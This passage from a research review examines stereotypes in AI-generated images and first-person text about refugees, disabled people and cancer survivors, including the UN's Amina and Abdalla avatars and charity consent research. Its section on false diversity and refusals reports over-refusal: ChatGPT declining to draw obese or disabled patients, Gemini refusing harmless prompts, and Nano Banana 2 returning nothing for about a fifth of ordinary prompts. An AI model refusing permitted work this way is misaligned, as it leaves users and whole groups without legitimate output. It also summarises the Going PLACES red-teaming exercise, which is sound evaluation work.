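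The researchers selected scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to produce stereotypes, so 52% is not the rate for prompts in general. They measured the gap between the two kinds of request only on Qwen-Image and the older Stable Diffusion 3. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score of four models on the open prompts, but it may follow explicit requests better.

Dai and colleagues then tried to reduce the stereotypes by having a language model rewrite the open prompts. A general instruction to make the pictures less stereotypical worked somewhat, but the pictures matched the scene less often, and the combined score fell by 0.8 points out of 100. When the researchers named the stereotype to avoid, the score rose by 8.6 points. A developer who wants better pictures of refugees or hungry children therefore probably has to name the usual clichés, which charities have been listing since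 the 1980s.

A determined user can also supply pictures, though few fundraisers with a deadline will take the trouble. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua told the US broadcaster NPR, in a story that Michigan Public republished, that he asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He then added about 40 images, including photos of his parents and of fashion shows, some of which he had retouched, and Midjourney produced the stylish older Africans he wanted.

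### Refugees, orphans and people in danger

The large benchmarks provide little evidence about how models depict poverty. *IMPLICIT-Bench* contains 73 scenes about socioeconomic status and 35 about nationality, but its automatic judges usually couldn't tell which side of the contrast a picture showed. Dai and colleagues warn that a low rate of stereotypes in these scenes does not mean the model avoids stereotypes.

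In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) tested prompts for people more like those whom charities depict. They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate a large batch of portraits for each of 40 prompts, including "a refugee" and "a volunteer". They lined up the faces and took the median value of every pixel to make one composite face per prompt. Software then matched each composite's skin tone to a ten-point scale, on which 10 is the darkest, and estimated the probability that the face was happy, sad or angry.

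| Prompt | Skin tone | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | 8 | 0.1% | 58.5% | 28.4% |
| Homeless person | 8 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 25.8% |
| Orphan | 7 | 0.0% | 26.0% | 47.8% |
| Volunteer | 7 | 72.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Philanthropist | 7 | 82.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Doctor | 5 | 0.1% | 35.2% | 17.5% |

The people who give help smile, except for the doctor, who looks rather gloomy, and the people who need help don't. The volunteer's skin tone is only one step lighter than the refugee's. Across all 40 prompts, the type of identity (marginalised, criminal, white-collar and so on) accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone.

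Stable Diffusion XL is now an old model, and the measurements are crude. The software measured skin tone from the colour of pixels, so if the model draws refugees in dim light, they will count as darker. Ding and colleagues also found that darker composites scored as angrier. That may be a fault in the image model, in the software that classifies emotions, or in both.

Clothing can also be stereotyped. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), models repeatedly drew a North Korean defector in worn-out clothing or with military-looking details, across output formats.

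A test of who rescues whom complicates the white saviour finding. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seven recent models to generate 4,200 images of floods, fires, drownings and other emergencies, plus 1,050 images of matching scenes without an emergency. When prompts didn't specify anyone's appearance, fewer than 5% of the people in danger and about 6% of the nearest bystanders had dark skin. But when prompts specified the bystander's skin tone, dark-skinned bystanders helped in 67% of images and light-skinned ones in 63%.

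A four-point difference is small, especially since three AI models labelled the images and their behaviour labels matched human labels only 88% of the time. Still, these results give no sign that image models generally depict white people as rescuers. The white saviour image seems to depend on a combination of words such as "volunteer", "children" and "Africa", which charities and travellers have used to caption a particular kind of photo. In images of ordinary emergencies, the more likely harm to dark-skinned people is that the models leave them out.

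### Disabled people and cancer survivors

When asked for a person with a disability, image models by default draw someone in a wheelchair. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, generating 100 images per prompt with each. The prompts asked for a "photo of a person with a disability", a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. The study compared the sets using CLIP, a model that converts each image into a list of numbers so that software can calculate how alike two images are. With Stable Diffusion XL, images from the general disability prompt had an average similarity of 0.90 to those of people with mobility impairment, 0.82 to those of deaf people and 0.81 to those of blind people. DALL·E 3, whose developer had taken more steps to diversify its output, showed a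 weaker tendency towards mobility impairment, with averages of 0.84 for mobility impairment, 0.79 for deaf people and 0.80 for blind people.

Tian and colleagues also asked for images of people with depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety disorders, and rated their mood in two ways. Software classified the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's images and 88% of DALL·E 3's. But when three people from a general online pool, not screened for disability, compared the pictures in pairs, they chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Both results could be right, because the software counted how many pictures were negative while the people compared how negative they were, and DALL·E 3 drew richer scenes with more emotional detail. A developer who relied on the software alone would have concluded that DALL·E 3's pictures were gentler.

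*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) reports newer and much larger tests, with 119,680 images from 17 models. Every model still drew mostly wheelchairs for "disabled" and "mobility impaired", and blind people often wore blindfolds. Older white women were about eight times as common in the disability images as in images from the same kinds of prompt that didn't mention disability, and almost 20 times as common for mobility impairment. Disability becomes more common with age, so some skew towards older people is accurate, but the skew towards white people is harder to defend.

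Lichtenberg and colleagues draw on a theory that stereotypes consist of the features that best distinguish a group from everyone else, even if many of its members lack them. A wheelchair, for example, instantly identifies the person in a picture as disabled. Captions probably reinforce the stereotype, since people seldom write "disabled" under a photo that shows no visible disability. The images with wheelchairs and blindfolds also scored highest on a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, so tuning a model to raise that score could easily produce more of them.

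Giving the person something to do helped a little. Pictures from prompts such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book" matched words like "confident" and "smart" more closely than pictures of a disabled person with no setting did. This comparison also relied on software, and no disabled people rated the images.

Image models make cancer survivors look too cheerful. In *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?*, Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues (2025) collected 160 images from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion in the spring of 2024, half of a "cancer survivor" and half of a "cancer patient". Pairs of coders judged each image without being told the prompt or the tool. They judged 80% of the survivors to be healthy, 69% happy, 80% white and 51% young adults. None of the survivors was overweight or in bed. Only 21% of the patients looked healthy and 31% happy, and 29% were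 in bed.

This is a better design than the Midjourney tests, although the blinding was imperfect because some of the people pictured wore clothes with "cancer survivor" written on them. The results matter because the models showed nearly all survivors as no longer ill, whereas the US National Cancer Institute counts everyone as a survivor from the day of diagnosis, including people who are still ill.

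*Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI?* (Varela-Rodríguez and Plage, 2025) found much the same in 262 images that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated from 33 prompts. Signs of treatment, such as hair loss or a hospital bed, appeared in 98% of the "patient" images but 52% of the "survivor" images. Scars appeared in only four images. The models relied instead on the colour pink and on ribbons, and Stable Diffusion drew ribbons growing out of a patient's chest in three images.

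Senft Everson and colleagues worry that idealised pictures pressure cancer survivors to hide how they feel, and that such pictures leave out survivors who aren't recovering. A developer who told a model to make vulnerable people look happier might improve its pictures of refugees but would make its pictures of cancer survivors worse.

### False diversity and refusals

The best-known overcorrection came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot drew German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black and Asian people. Google later explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It also admitted that the model had become far too cautious and had refused some harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months.

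The same mistake could affect a charity appeal. Myanmar's army drove the Rohingya out because of their ethnicity, so a picture of a Rohingya camp with a random mix of ethnicities would hide the reason the camp exists. A request for "a hungry child" doesn't specify a place or event, so showing a range of children is a reasonable default.

When an image model refuses harmless requests, it can leave whole groups out of its pictures. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024) gave ChatGPT and Midjourney plain prompts about patients in December 2023 and again in April 2024. ChatGPT refused to draw a "Patient with BMI above 30.0", citing its content policy. It drew one picture of a physically disabled patient consulting a doctor in December but refused the same request in April. A clinic making a leaflet could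 have got a picture of a patient with cancer or diabetes, but not of a disabled patient. The test was small and exploratory, and OpenAI has since replaced that image model.

Larger tests suggest that the problem extended beyond ChatGPT. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal, contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. Over-refusal was widespread in the five models tested. Because the prompts were designed to trigger refusals, the results don't measure how often ordinary users would be refused.

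The scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench* are much more ordinary, but Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the open prompts, mostly those about race, religion and profession. Some of these may have been technical failures. But GPT Image 2 returned an image for 99.7% of the same prompts, so little in them required a refusal. The missing images also make the two models' stereotype scores hard to compare. Nano Banana 2 scored lower, but its score covers only the images it produced.

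### Whether stereotypes return through training data

Alenichev warns that synthetic stereotypes will train the next generation of models. Many researchers share this concern but usually describe it as a possibility. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), which examines 24,000 images from two image models and Google's image search, says later models could become even more biased if such pictures contaminate the training data.

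Even if developers collect such pictures without filtering them, the stereotype grows only if the synthetic pictures are more stereotyped than the existing photographs. Suppose that 80% of existing photos of volunteers in Africa show a white volunteer. Adding synthetic pictures with the same share changes nothing, but if 95% of them show a white volunteer and they make up a quarter of the next training set, the overall share rises to about 84%. A model trained on that set could then exaggerate the share further. The guidance setting makes this plausible, but the size of the effect depends on numbers that developers don't publish.

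The tests described so far can't show whether training on synthetic pictures affects how models draw people in need. Midjourney seemed to improve between 2023 and 2024, when synthetic pictures were already spreading, while Nano Banana Pro drew white saviours at the end of 2025. But the models came from different companies, and the testers used different prompts. A proper test would compare two models that differed only in how many synthetic pictures they had trained on. Google can at least recognise its own models' pictures, because it puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in all of them.

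Adding good pictures to the training data should improve models, just as bad ones can make them worse. Teddy Ruge, a Ugandan entrepreneur, wants Africans to contribute so many pictures that they overwhelm the old ones. The article published by Bond suggests that a large AI company pay 50 community organisations in the global South to generate 500 images a week each, which comes to 1.3 million a year. Although LAION-5B, a collection that developers used to train Stable Diffusion, has nearly six billion captioned pictures, what a model draws for "refugee" depends mainly on the pictures with captions like that, and a million new ones among those could make a real difference.

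However, the organisations would start from today's models and would have to discard any stereotypes those models produced. The article's other idea, a women's cooperative in Bangladesh that trains a model on photographs its members took, would depend much less on the defaults of today's models.

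## Tests of how text models speak for vulnerable groups

The newsletter editor who wants a story about a woman who fled Sudan can ask a chatbot to write it in the third person ("Amal packed before dawn") or in the first person, as if the woman were telling it herself ("I packed before dawn"). Either version can stereotype refugees, as a picture can, but the first-person version also has the apparent authority of someone who was there.

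Research on third-person stories looks mainly at who appears in them and what they get to do. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of ageing in model-written stories, cites earlier findings that when a prompt doesn't specify anyone's identity, stories often leave minority groups out or give them subordinate roles. The study itself looks at which characters resolve the central conflict. That measure would suit refugee stories, since critics of charity appeals have long objected to portrayals of people as only waiting for help.

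*TALES* (2025), a paper on culture in model-written stories, cites a finding that stories about richer countries are more distinctive than those about poorer ones. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found sameness and cultural stereotyping in stories by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The editor's story about Sudan is therefore likely to be vaguer than one about Denmark.

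### Measuring caricature

Most measurements concern first-person voices, because researchers in social science and product design hoped that models could stand in for survey respondents. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a way to measure whether such a voice is a caricature. They define a caricature as a portrayal that sets someone apart from other people by exaggerating the features that define their group.

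One example is a nonbinary person who comments on computers and electronics in an online forum. GPT-4's comments were about computers when it wrote as "a person", but mostly about identity and LGBTQ+ activism when it wrote as a nonbinary person.

To score this, the researchers generated 100 comments by the nonbinary persona about computers. For comparison, they also generated comments by "a person" about computers and comments by the nonbinary persona with no topic given. They then took two measurements.

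The first measure, individuation, is how easily software can distinguish the persona's comments about computers from those of "a person". A classifier trains on 80% of the comments and predicts the source of the rest. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a refugee may well have unusual views on asylum law.

The second, exaggeration, places the comments on a scale that runs from the topic to the identity. If *a* is the average position of the persona's comments about computers, *b* that of the "person" comments and *c* that of the persona's comments with no topic, the score is (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*). For example, if *a* is 0.2, *b* is −0.2 and *c* is 0.3, the score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, which means the persona's comments about computers are four fifths of the way from discussing computers to discussing being nonbinary.

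Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on GPT-4, and the classifier beat chance for all of them. In the forum setting, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for general topics, such as health, than for specific ones. They didn't test refugees, but if the pattern for topics holds for them, a request for "a refugee's thoughts on health" will produce more of a caricature than one about a refugee trying to replace a lost inhaler.

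The method can miss stereotypes that fit the topic. For example, comments by the "woman" persona scored low on exaggeration, although one was an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner.

### Comparing models with members of the group

CoMPosT compares a model's output only with more of its own output. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some members of the group answered questions as themselves, and some people outside it answered as they imagined a member would. In the summer of 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna) and told them to speak from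 the perspective of that identity.

The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the imitators'. On the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?", the six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for white people. On political questions, the problem persisted for the first two groups but mostly disappeared for white people. It didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, but identity made little difference to anyone's answer on that task.

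Wang and colleagues use the term "misportrayal" for cases where a model speaks for a group the way an outsider imitating its members would. GPT-4, writing as a visually impaired person about immigration, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to sound blind might well write that, but a blind person would have little reason to bring it up.

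The result for impaired vision may be somewhat inflated because the category included colour-blind people, who would write less about being unable to see than a model that took "impaired vision" to mean blindness. This doesn't affect the result for nonbinary people.

The second fault is flattening, meaning that a model's answers vary less than those of real members of the group. All four models did this on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. When answering as nonbinary people, the models repeatedly produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while a real participant explained that either "he" or "they" was fine.

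Wang and colleagues trace both faults to training. Text on the internet seldom records who wrote it, so a phrase like "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind person. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. The problem is probably worse for refugees than for most of the groups in the study, because aid agencies, journalists and politicians write so much of the English text about them.

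Two remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name typical of Black Americans, rather than the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of real Black men and women. Raising the randomness setting added some variety, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers varied as much as people's did. The researchers expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same faults, but they make no claim about models trained differently.

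### Whether newer models do better

Tests of how models speak for disabled people suggest that models have become more positive without becoming more accurate. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post. They compared the resulting 1,080 posts with 1,250 that disabled people had written on Reddit. Software rated at least 96% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the real posts as negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no sign of depression even when the prompt specified a person with depression. The models used words like "inclusion", "journey" and "grateful" more often, while the Reddit users wrote more about jobs, pain and doctors.

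The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The prompts asked people to introduce themselves, which is a cheerful kind of post, whereas many people write to a forum because something has gone wrong, and 204 of the real posts came from a depression forum. But even if all 204 were negative, about 44% of the others were too, so the models were still far too cheerful.

Models make the opposite error when they answer questionnaires. Bombieri and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and other models filled in surveys as disabled people and gave their personas less education, lower incomes and less satisfying lives. Some of this may be accurate, because disabled people often have lower incomes. To tell stereotype from fact, researchers would need to compare the answers with real survey figures.

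The three models that wrote the posts are at least two years old, and the best models of 2026 may well write more convincing characters. But developers still have good reason to train models away from negative text about disabled people, so the posts may stay cheerful even as models become more capable.

Stereotypes are also hard to detect reliably, even when a detector scores well in tests. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, added a stereotype detector to a system that simulates people with Down syndrome. It scored 99% on Down syndrome stereotypes, but the test set contained only 34 of them, and GPT-4 had generated most of the examples from 30 seed sentences. The researchers interviewed ten caregivers and professionals and found that stereotypes could also come from the model's tone and the interface's design, and that people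 struggled to define a stereotype.

Recent work on displaced and homeless people mostly concerns claims about these groups rather than text written in a member's voice. *WarBias* (2026) is a set of stereotypes about internally displaced people and veterans for testing models. Some items, such as the claim that displaced people "constantly depend on assistance", could describe the people shown in an old famine appeal. Others accuse them of crime, disloyalty or collaborating with an occupier. A developer who checked a refugee story only for pitying stereotypes would miss these accusations.

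In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognise bias against homeless people in posts, news and council meetings. The models too often labelled text as opposing local services, even when it supported them, because they treated any mention of housing as a sign of opposition. A filter built on such a model could block a shelter's appeal.

### Amina and Abdalla

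In May 2025 the United Nations University, a research institution, held a workshop on two talking avatars. Amina plays a middle-aged woman in the Metche refugee camp in Chad. Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group whose violence drove many people into such camps. Eduardo Albrecht, a senior fellow at the university, developed the avatars with students after a class discussion, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025).

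Albrecht (2025) explains in *Does the United Nations need agents?* that aid workers would question Amina when a real survey was too slow or dangerous, and that negotiators would practise on Abdalla. The two could also talk to each other to rehearse dialogue between communities. Albrecht adds that Amina's quick answers could help persuade donors about which population to put first.

An automated "anthropologist agent" collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles to build each avatar, along with folklore, religious texts, local news and social media. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the most relevant passages and GPT-4o mini turns them into a spoken reply. HeyGen, a company that makes video avatars, supplied the moving face.

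Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys outside its collection, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer real refugees were most likely to give. Amina got 16 right.

| Question | Real refugees | Amina's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Yes, in Sudan | Wrong |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | Yes | Wrong |
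| Have you ever borrowed money? | 58% had | Yes | Right |
| Which hazards did you meet on the journey? | 36% named physical assault, 32% extortion | Assault, extortion and illegal taxes | Right |

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Albrecht warns that the sample is small and that the avatar may answer differently next time. Some questions also overlap, such as the two about whether most of the refugees are women and children. Someone who knew nothing about Metche and always chose the bleaker answer would have correctly answered three of the four questions Amina got wrong, though probably not the one about breastfeeding.

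The scoring also builds in the flattening that Wang and colleagues measured. A survey can report that 58% of people have borrowed money, but a single invented woman has to say yes or no, and her "yes" leaves out the other 42%. Sometimes the avatar sounds like a survey report, as when it answered a question about the camp's population by saying that "nearly 90 per cent of the refugees here are women and children". People of Color in Tech noted that a reporter for the technology site 404 Media found the avatars' answers "generic and stilted".

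Workshop participants in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) objected to the avatars for reasons beyond inaccuracy. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their stories. Participants said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Others worried that the avatars would reinforce aid workers' biases, or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering".

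The published conversation between the avatars supports the worry about sanitising. Abdalla, whose force is accused of crimes against humanity, agrees with Amina about clean water, safe spaces for women and the value of education. Amina calls his attitude encouraging but adds that he must act on his words. Albrecht sees "surprising points of agreement" here, but they more likely arise because the same agreeable model generates both avatars' words. A negotiator who practised with the Abdalla avatar might be badly prepared for a real commander.

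Albrecht replied that the avatars were meant to start a discussion, not to serve as a finished tool, and that such personas should complement contact with refugees. He wants the communities portrayed to have the power to approve, change or reject the personas. In the paper, he recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review a persona like Amina. The paper's acknowledgements list students, an art director and a former MSF staff member, but no refugee organisation.

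His main defence, which resembles Kershaw's "compared to what?", is that Albrecht's simulated answers may be better than no data where fighting or disease makes a survey impossible. But the avatar can only recombine existing documents, which an ordinary chatbot could summarise with the percentages, dates and sources intact. Giving the avatar a face and having it speak in the first person adds no information about the camp, though it may make a user more willing to listen.

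### Fiction and invented testimony

When a novelist asks a model for a chapter narrated by a woman who fled Sudan, the novel's readers will know that she is invented. A flat or exaggerated narrator is still a fault, but the novelist can revise the chapter. A model that refused such requests would help to keep refugees out of fiction.

Staff training is similar, because the trainees know that nobody real is speaking. Participants at the UN University workshop thought aid workers could use personas to notice their own prejudices before meeting real communities. Accuracy matters more in training than in a novel, since trainees will act on what they learn. Wang and colleagues also see a case for simulation in pilot studies, or where taking part would distress people.

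Invented testimony is an account that its audience is meant to accept as a real person's experience, although no such person gave it. It can be in the first person or the third, so "Amal, 34, lost two sons" in an annual report counts as much as "I lost two sons". The UN's withdrawn film with an artificial Burundian survivor was invented testimony. In *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the avatar Amina told 404 Media that it had fled Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was trying to keep its children safe. This account is a performance on a website that introduces Amina as a simulation, but it would be invented testimony in a funding proposal, where it would serve as false evidence about a real war.

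*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya, in which short conversations with a model raised support for refugees. Charities therefore have some reason to be tempted to use such models.

Invented witnesses, like synthetic pictures, can make real ones easier to dismiss. Novak (2025), in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People in Gaza*, describes Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers decided he was AI-generated because of misspelt words on a blanket in his photo, and he couldn't convince them otherwise. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, warn that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented events.

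The same 300 words can be fiction in an anthology and invented testimony in an appeal, so a model can't tell them apart from the story alone. It has to look at the rest of the request:

- **Where the text will appear.** A novel, a role-play or a training exercise tells its audience that the speaker is invented. An appeal, a news report, a witness statement or a survey result implies the opposite unless it carries a clear disclosure.
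- **Whether the user wants readers to believe it.** Requests to make a story "sound like a real testimonial", or to add a name, an age and a pull quote for a donor page, point towards deception.
- **What it would be used to prove.** A narrator's memory of her mother's kitchen proves nothing to anyone. A dated account of which militia burned which village could influence a court, a journalist or a donor.
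- **Whether a real account lies behind it.** If one does, the model's job is to protect the speaker without changing what she said.

Anonymising a real account needs the most care because the model can end up inventing details. If the editor pastes in a client's case notes, the model can remove her name, replace her village with "a town in Darfur" and leave out the unusual job that would identify her. These changes make the account less precise but keep it true. If the model moves her to a different town, gives her a third child or adds a line of dialogue, the account becomes partly fiction. Because models strongly tend to flatten differences between people, it may also remove whatever was odd about her story and make it more like a typical refugee's. The client is the best person to catch these changes, and she also needs to agree to publication.

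In the original request, the editor calls the woman fictional but asks for a newsletter story, so it is unclear whether the story would be fiction or invented testimony. That depends on whether the newsletter's readers will also learn that she is fictional.

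## What the people depicted say

A refugee can correct a chatbot's version of her story only if someone shows it to her. Charities have often failed to show people even the photographs taken of them. Researchers spoke to 44 people in Jordan, Bangladesh and Niger who had appeared, or whose families had appeared, in Save the Children's films, adverts or articles. Only one had ever received a copy of a photograph.

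### What people knew when they agreed

Save the Children commissioned that research. *The People in the Pictures* (Warrington and Crombie, 2017) describes 39 interviews and 21 focus groups held in those three countries and Britain between November 2014 and July 2015. The 202 participants were 53 contributors (people who had appeared in the charity's material, and some of their close relatives), 130 other people from similar communities and 19 staff. Crombie was the charity's director of creative content, and everyone interviewed worked for the charity or took part in its programmes. The participants had good reason to be polite, so their criticisms probably deserve more weight than their praise.

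British contributors said staff had explained each step and kept checking that they were comfortable. In the other countries, almost everyone remembered signing a consent form, but most had only a vague idea of what the pictures were for. A mother in Niger, whom the report calls Zara, agreed to filming while her son was critically ill. She couldn't understand the form, and she didn't ask about the film because all she wanted was for him to recover. She told the interviewer she would agree again because "they have saved his life", and she seems to have thought of the filming and the treatment as one thing.

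Some of these interviews took place a year or two after the filming, so people may have forgotten what staff told them. But the charity was still using many of the pictures, and people who can't remember what they agreed to would find it hard to object to a new use.

Some people agreed because they wanted to be heard, and several in Jordan called their contribution a message to the world. Others hoped for help or felt they owed the charity something. A British mother thought it only fair, since Save the Children had helped her when she needed a cooker. A woman in Bangladesh who attended a clinic the charity supported let staff photograph her because they said they needed the picture. Warrington and Crombie conclude that the relationship with the charity was probably the strongest influence on people's decisions. A user who tells a model that the person in an uploaded photo agreed may be right,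 even if that person felt unable to refuse.

Poor explanations also made people hide more than they wanted to. Women in Zaatari, a camp for Syrian refugees in Jordan, covered their faces for the camera. Some said later that they wouldn't have done so if they had known the purpose.

Most contributors were satisfied with how the charity had portrayed them, though some were sad to see images of their children ill. They complained more about how staff had treated them. Photographers arrived without notice, and nobody came back with the pictures. A father in Zaatari said the visitors "only took some snapshots and they left". A staff member said one woman in Bangladesh had refused to pose because the charity was collecting money that never reached her.

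Contributors also had little chance to object to the words around a picture. One poster showed a crying baby with the line "He's so sick, he could die before you've read your paper". The researchers hesitated before showing it to the baby's mother, who didn't seem distressed. But charities often write such lines after the photographer has gone home, when the family is hard to reach. The user who wants to add a cardboard sign to a homeless man's photo would likewise be adding something the man didn't agree to, even if he agreed to the photo.

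Participants in all four countries wanted pictures to show solutions as well as problems. Many preferred films in which contributors spoke for themselves, an approach later used in an appeal led by a Kenyan health worker. Several people in Niger quoted a Hausa proverb, "A song sounds sweeter from the author's mouth." Bond (2017) reported that Save the Children had revised its image guidelines after the research and was developing an app for informed consent.

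### Disagreement about suffering and anonymity

The same research shows how little agreement a charity or a model can expect. The table also includes two groups from an earlier, unpublished 2010 Save the Children study, which Warrington and Crombie summarise. That study involved 156 people in Gaza, India, Afghanistan and Kenya.

| Who | What they wanted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Women in a focus group in Niger | Show children's suffering | People who are able to help will then do so |
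| Women in a British focus group | Keep their own children out of pictures of poverty | The picture could label a child for life |
| A Syrian father in Zaatari | Show the gardens that refugees had made | Syrians can create beautiful things after losing everything |
| Some women in Zaatari, or their relatives | Take no more pictures, and stop using the old ones | Others might think badly of women pictured alone |
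| Somali refugees in Kenya (2010) | Don't show children on their own | It shames the family for seeming not to care for them |
| Women in Delhi (2010) | Show their clean, organised homes | The charity had shown children playing on a nearby rubbish dump |

People in the same group also disagreed. One of the British women said she would go on television if her children were hungry and it might bring help. Another said she had been in a dire situation and would never have done it.

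The disagreement depends partly on who will see the picture. British contributors live among the audience for the adverts, and some Syrians feared reprisals against relatives at home. The neighbours of a mother in rural Niger are much less likely to see a poster in London. The risk of being recognised is a reason to use the invented child in the fundraiser's appeal, because her picture can show hunger without labelling anyone's real daughter. But an invented child would not help the people in Zaatari who wanted the world to hear from them. One girl there told Crombie, "I want to take the photos, not be an object".

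Warrington and Crombie did their research before image generators existed, so they couldn't ask whether people would rather have an invented person take their place. I know of no later study that has asked people in charity pictures this, although the case for using synthetic images to protect them depends heavily on the answer. The firmest rejection of any machine-made likeness comes from the United Nations University workshop on the avatar Amina, but I can't tell from the published account whether any participants were refugees.

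### How South Asian and African participants judged image models

Researchers have asked members of several groups to judge images that models generate. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, most of them academics or people who worked in museums and the arts. The participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran 120 prompts through four image models of the time. Each participant then judged pictures from four or five of the prompts.

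A Pakistani participant who prompted a model with "People spending their day in Peshawar" got a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and said it lacked the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. An Indian participant objected that the models made the villages of Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, look dirty, when the villages are clean and beautiful "even if there is poverty". A picture could leave out the dirt and include the missing detail while still showing that people are poor.

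The most useful example came from an academic who is Dalit, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. Pictures of a Dalit person's daily life showed dirt and hardship, but none of the community's songs or dances. When the prompt described a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the models drew an upper-caste celebration, so the scene became happier only by losing its Dalit culture. A developer who told a model to make its pictures of poor people more cheerful might get the same result.

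Qadri and colleagues recruited only English speakers and acknowledge that the participants were probably mostly urban and upper-class. People who live in a slum might have different complaints about a picture of one. The women in Niger, for instance, were more worried that nobody would see their children's hunger.

*Going PLACES* reports a much larger red-teaming exercise, in which more than 500 people, mostly students, deliberately looked for prompts that would make a model fail. They took part through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The organisers encouraged them to use prompts that sounded innocent, and they submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures that they considered harmful.

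At their training workshops, the organisers showed an image that a model had generated from the prompt "Indian man eating with hands on a street". It showed a malnourished-looking, half-dressed man sitting in the middle of the road with food in his hand. For the workshops in Nigeria and Ghana, they changed "Indian" to "African", and the model made the same mistake. Eating with the hands is normal in much of India and Africa, but the images linked it with destitution. The organisers picked this example to make a point, so it can't show how often this happens.

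The students also found that a prompt about an Indian child playing at a construction site produced children working there. When a student in Ghana asked for "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning a surgeon from the Ewe people, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. That image would be wrong under any custom, but other complaints depended on local ones. A student in Karnataka expected Indian children to greet their elders by touching their feet, but the model showed them shaking hands. In Ghana, a student objected to a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown on. A model could hardly learn every such custom, and some of them will conflict.

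An ordinary safety filter would miss many of these stereotypes. The researchers ran the pictures through ShieldGemma 2, Google's image classifier, and it passed half of those that students had marked as stereotypes. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so a developer who relies on such a filter has no protection against demeaning pictures. Finding them by hand is hard on the people who do it. About 39% of the students in Punjab used the mental health counsellor the organisers provided.

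*Going PLACES* appeared in 2026, but its students used models such as Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are now several generations old, so it can't show whether current models have improved since Qadri's focus groups. The newer tests suggest they have improved only partly. Nano Banana Pro, for example, still drew white saviours.

### Disabled people and the wheelchair

In *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (2024), Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues held focus groups in which disabled people judged pictures of disability. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) repeated and extended the work with automated counts. Nearly 100% of the pictures for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. Other pictures showed people in shorts, which emphasised their disability, and people with a chronic illness were often shown in hospital beds with their faces covered.

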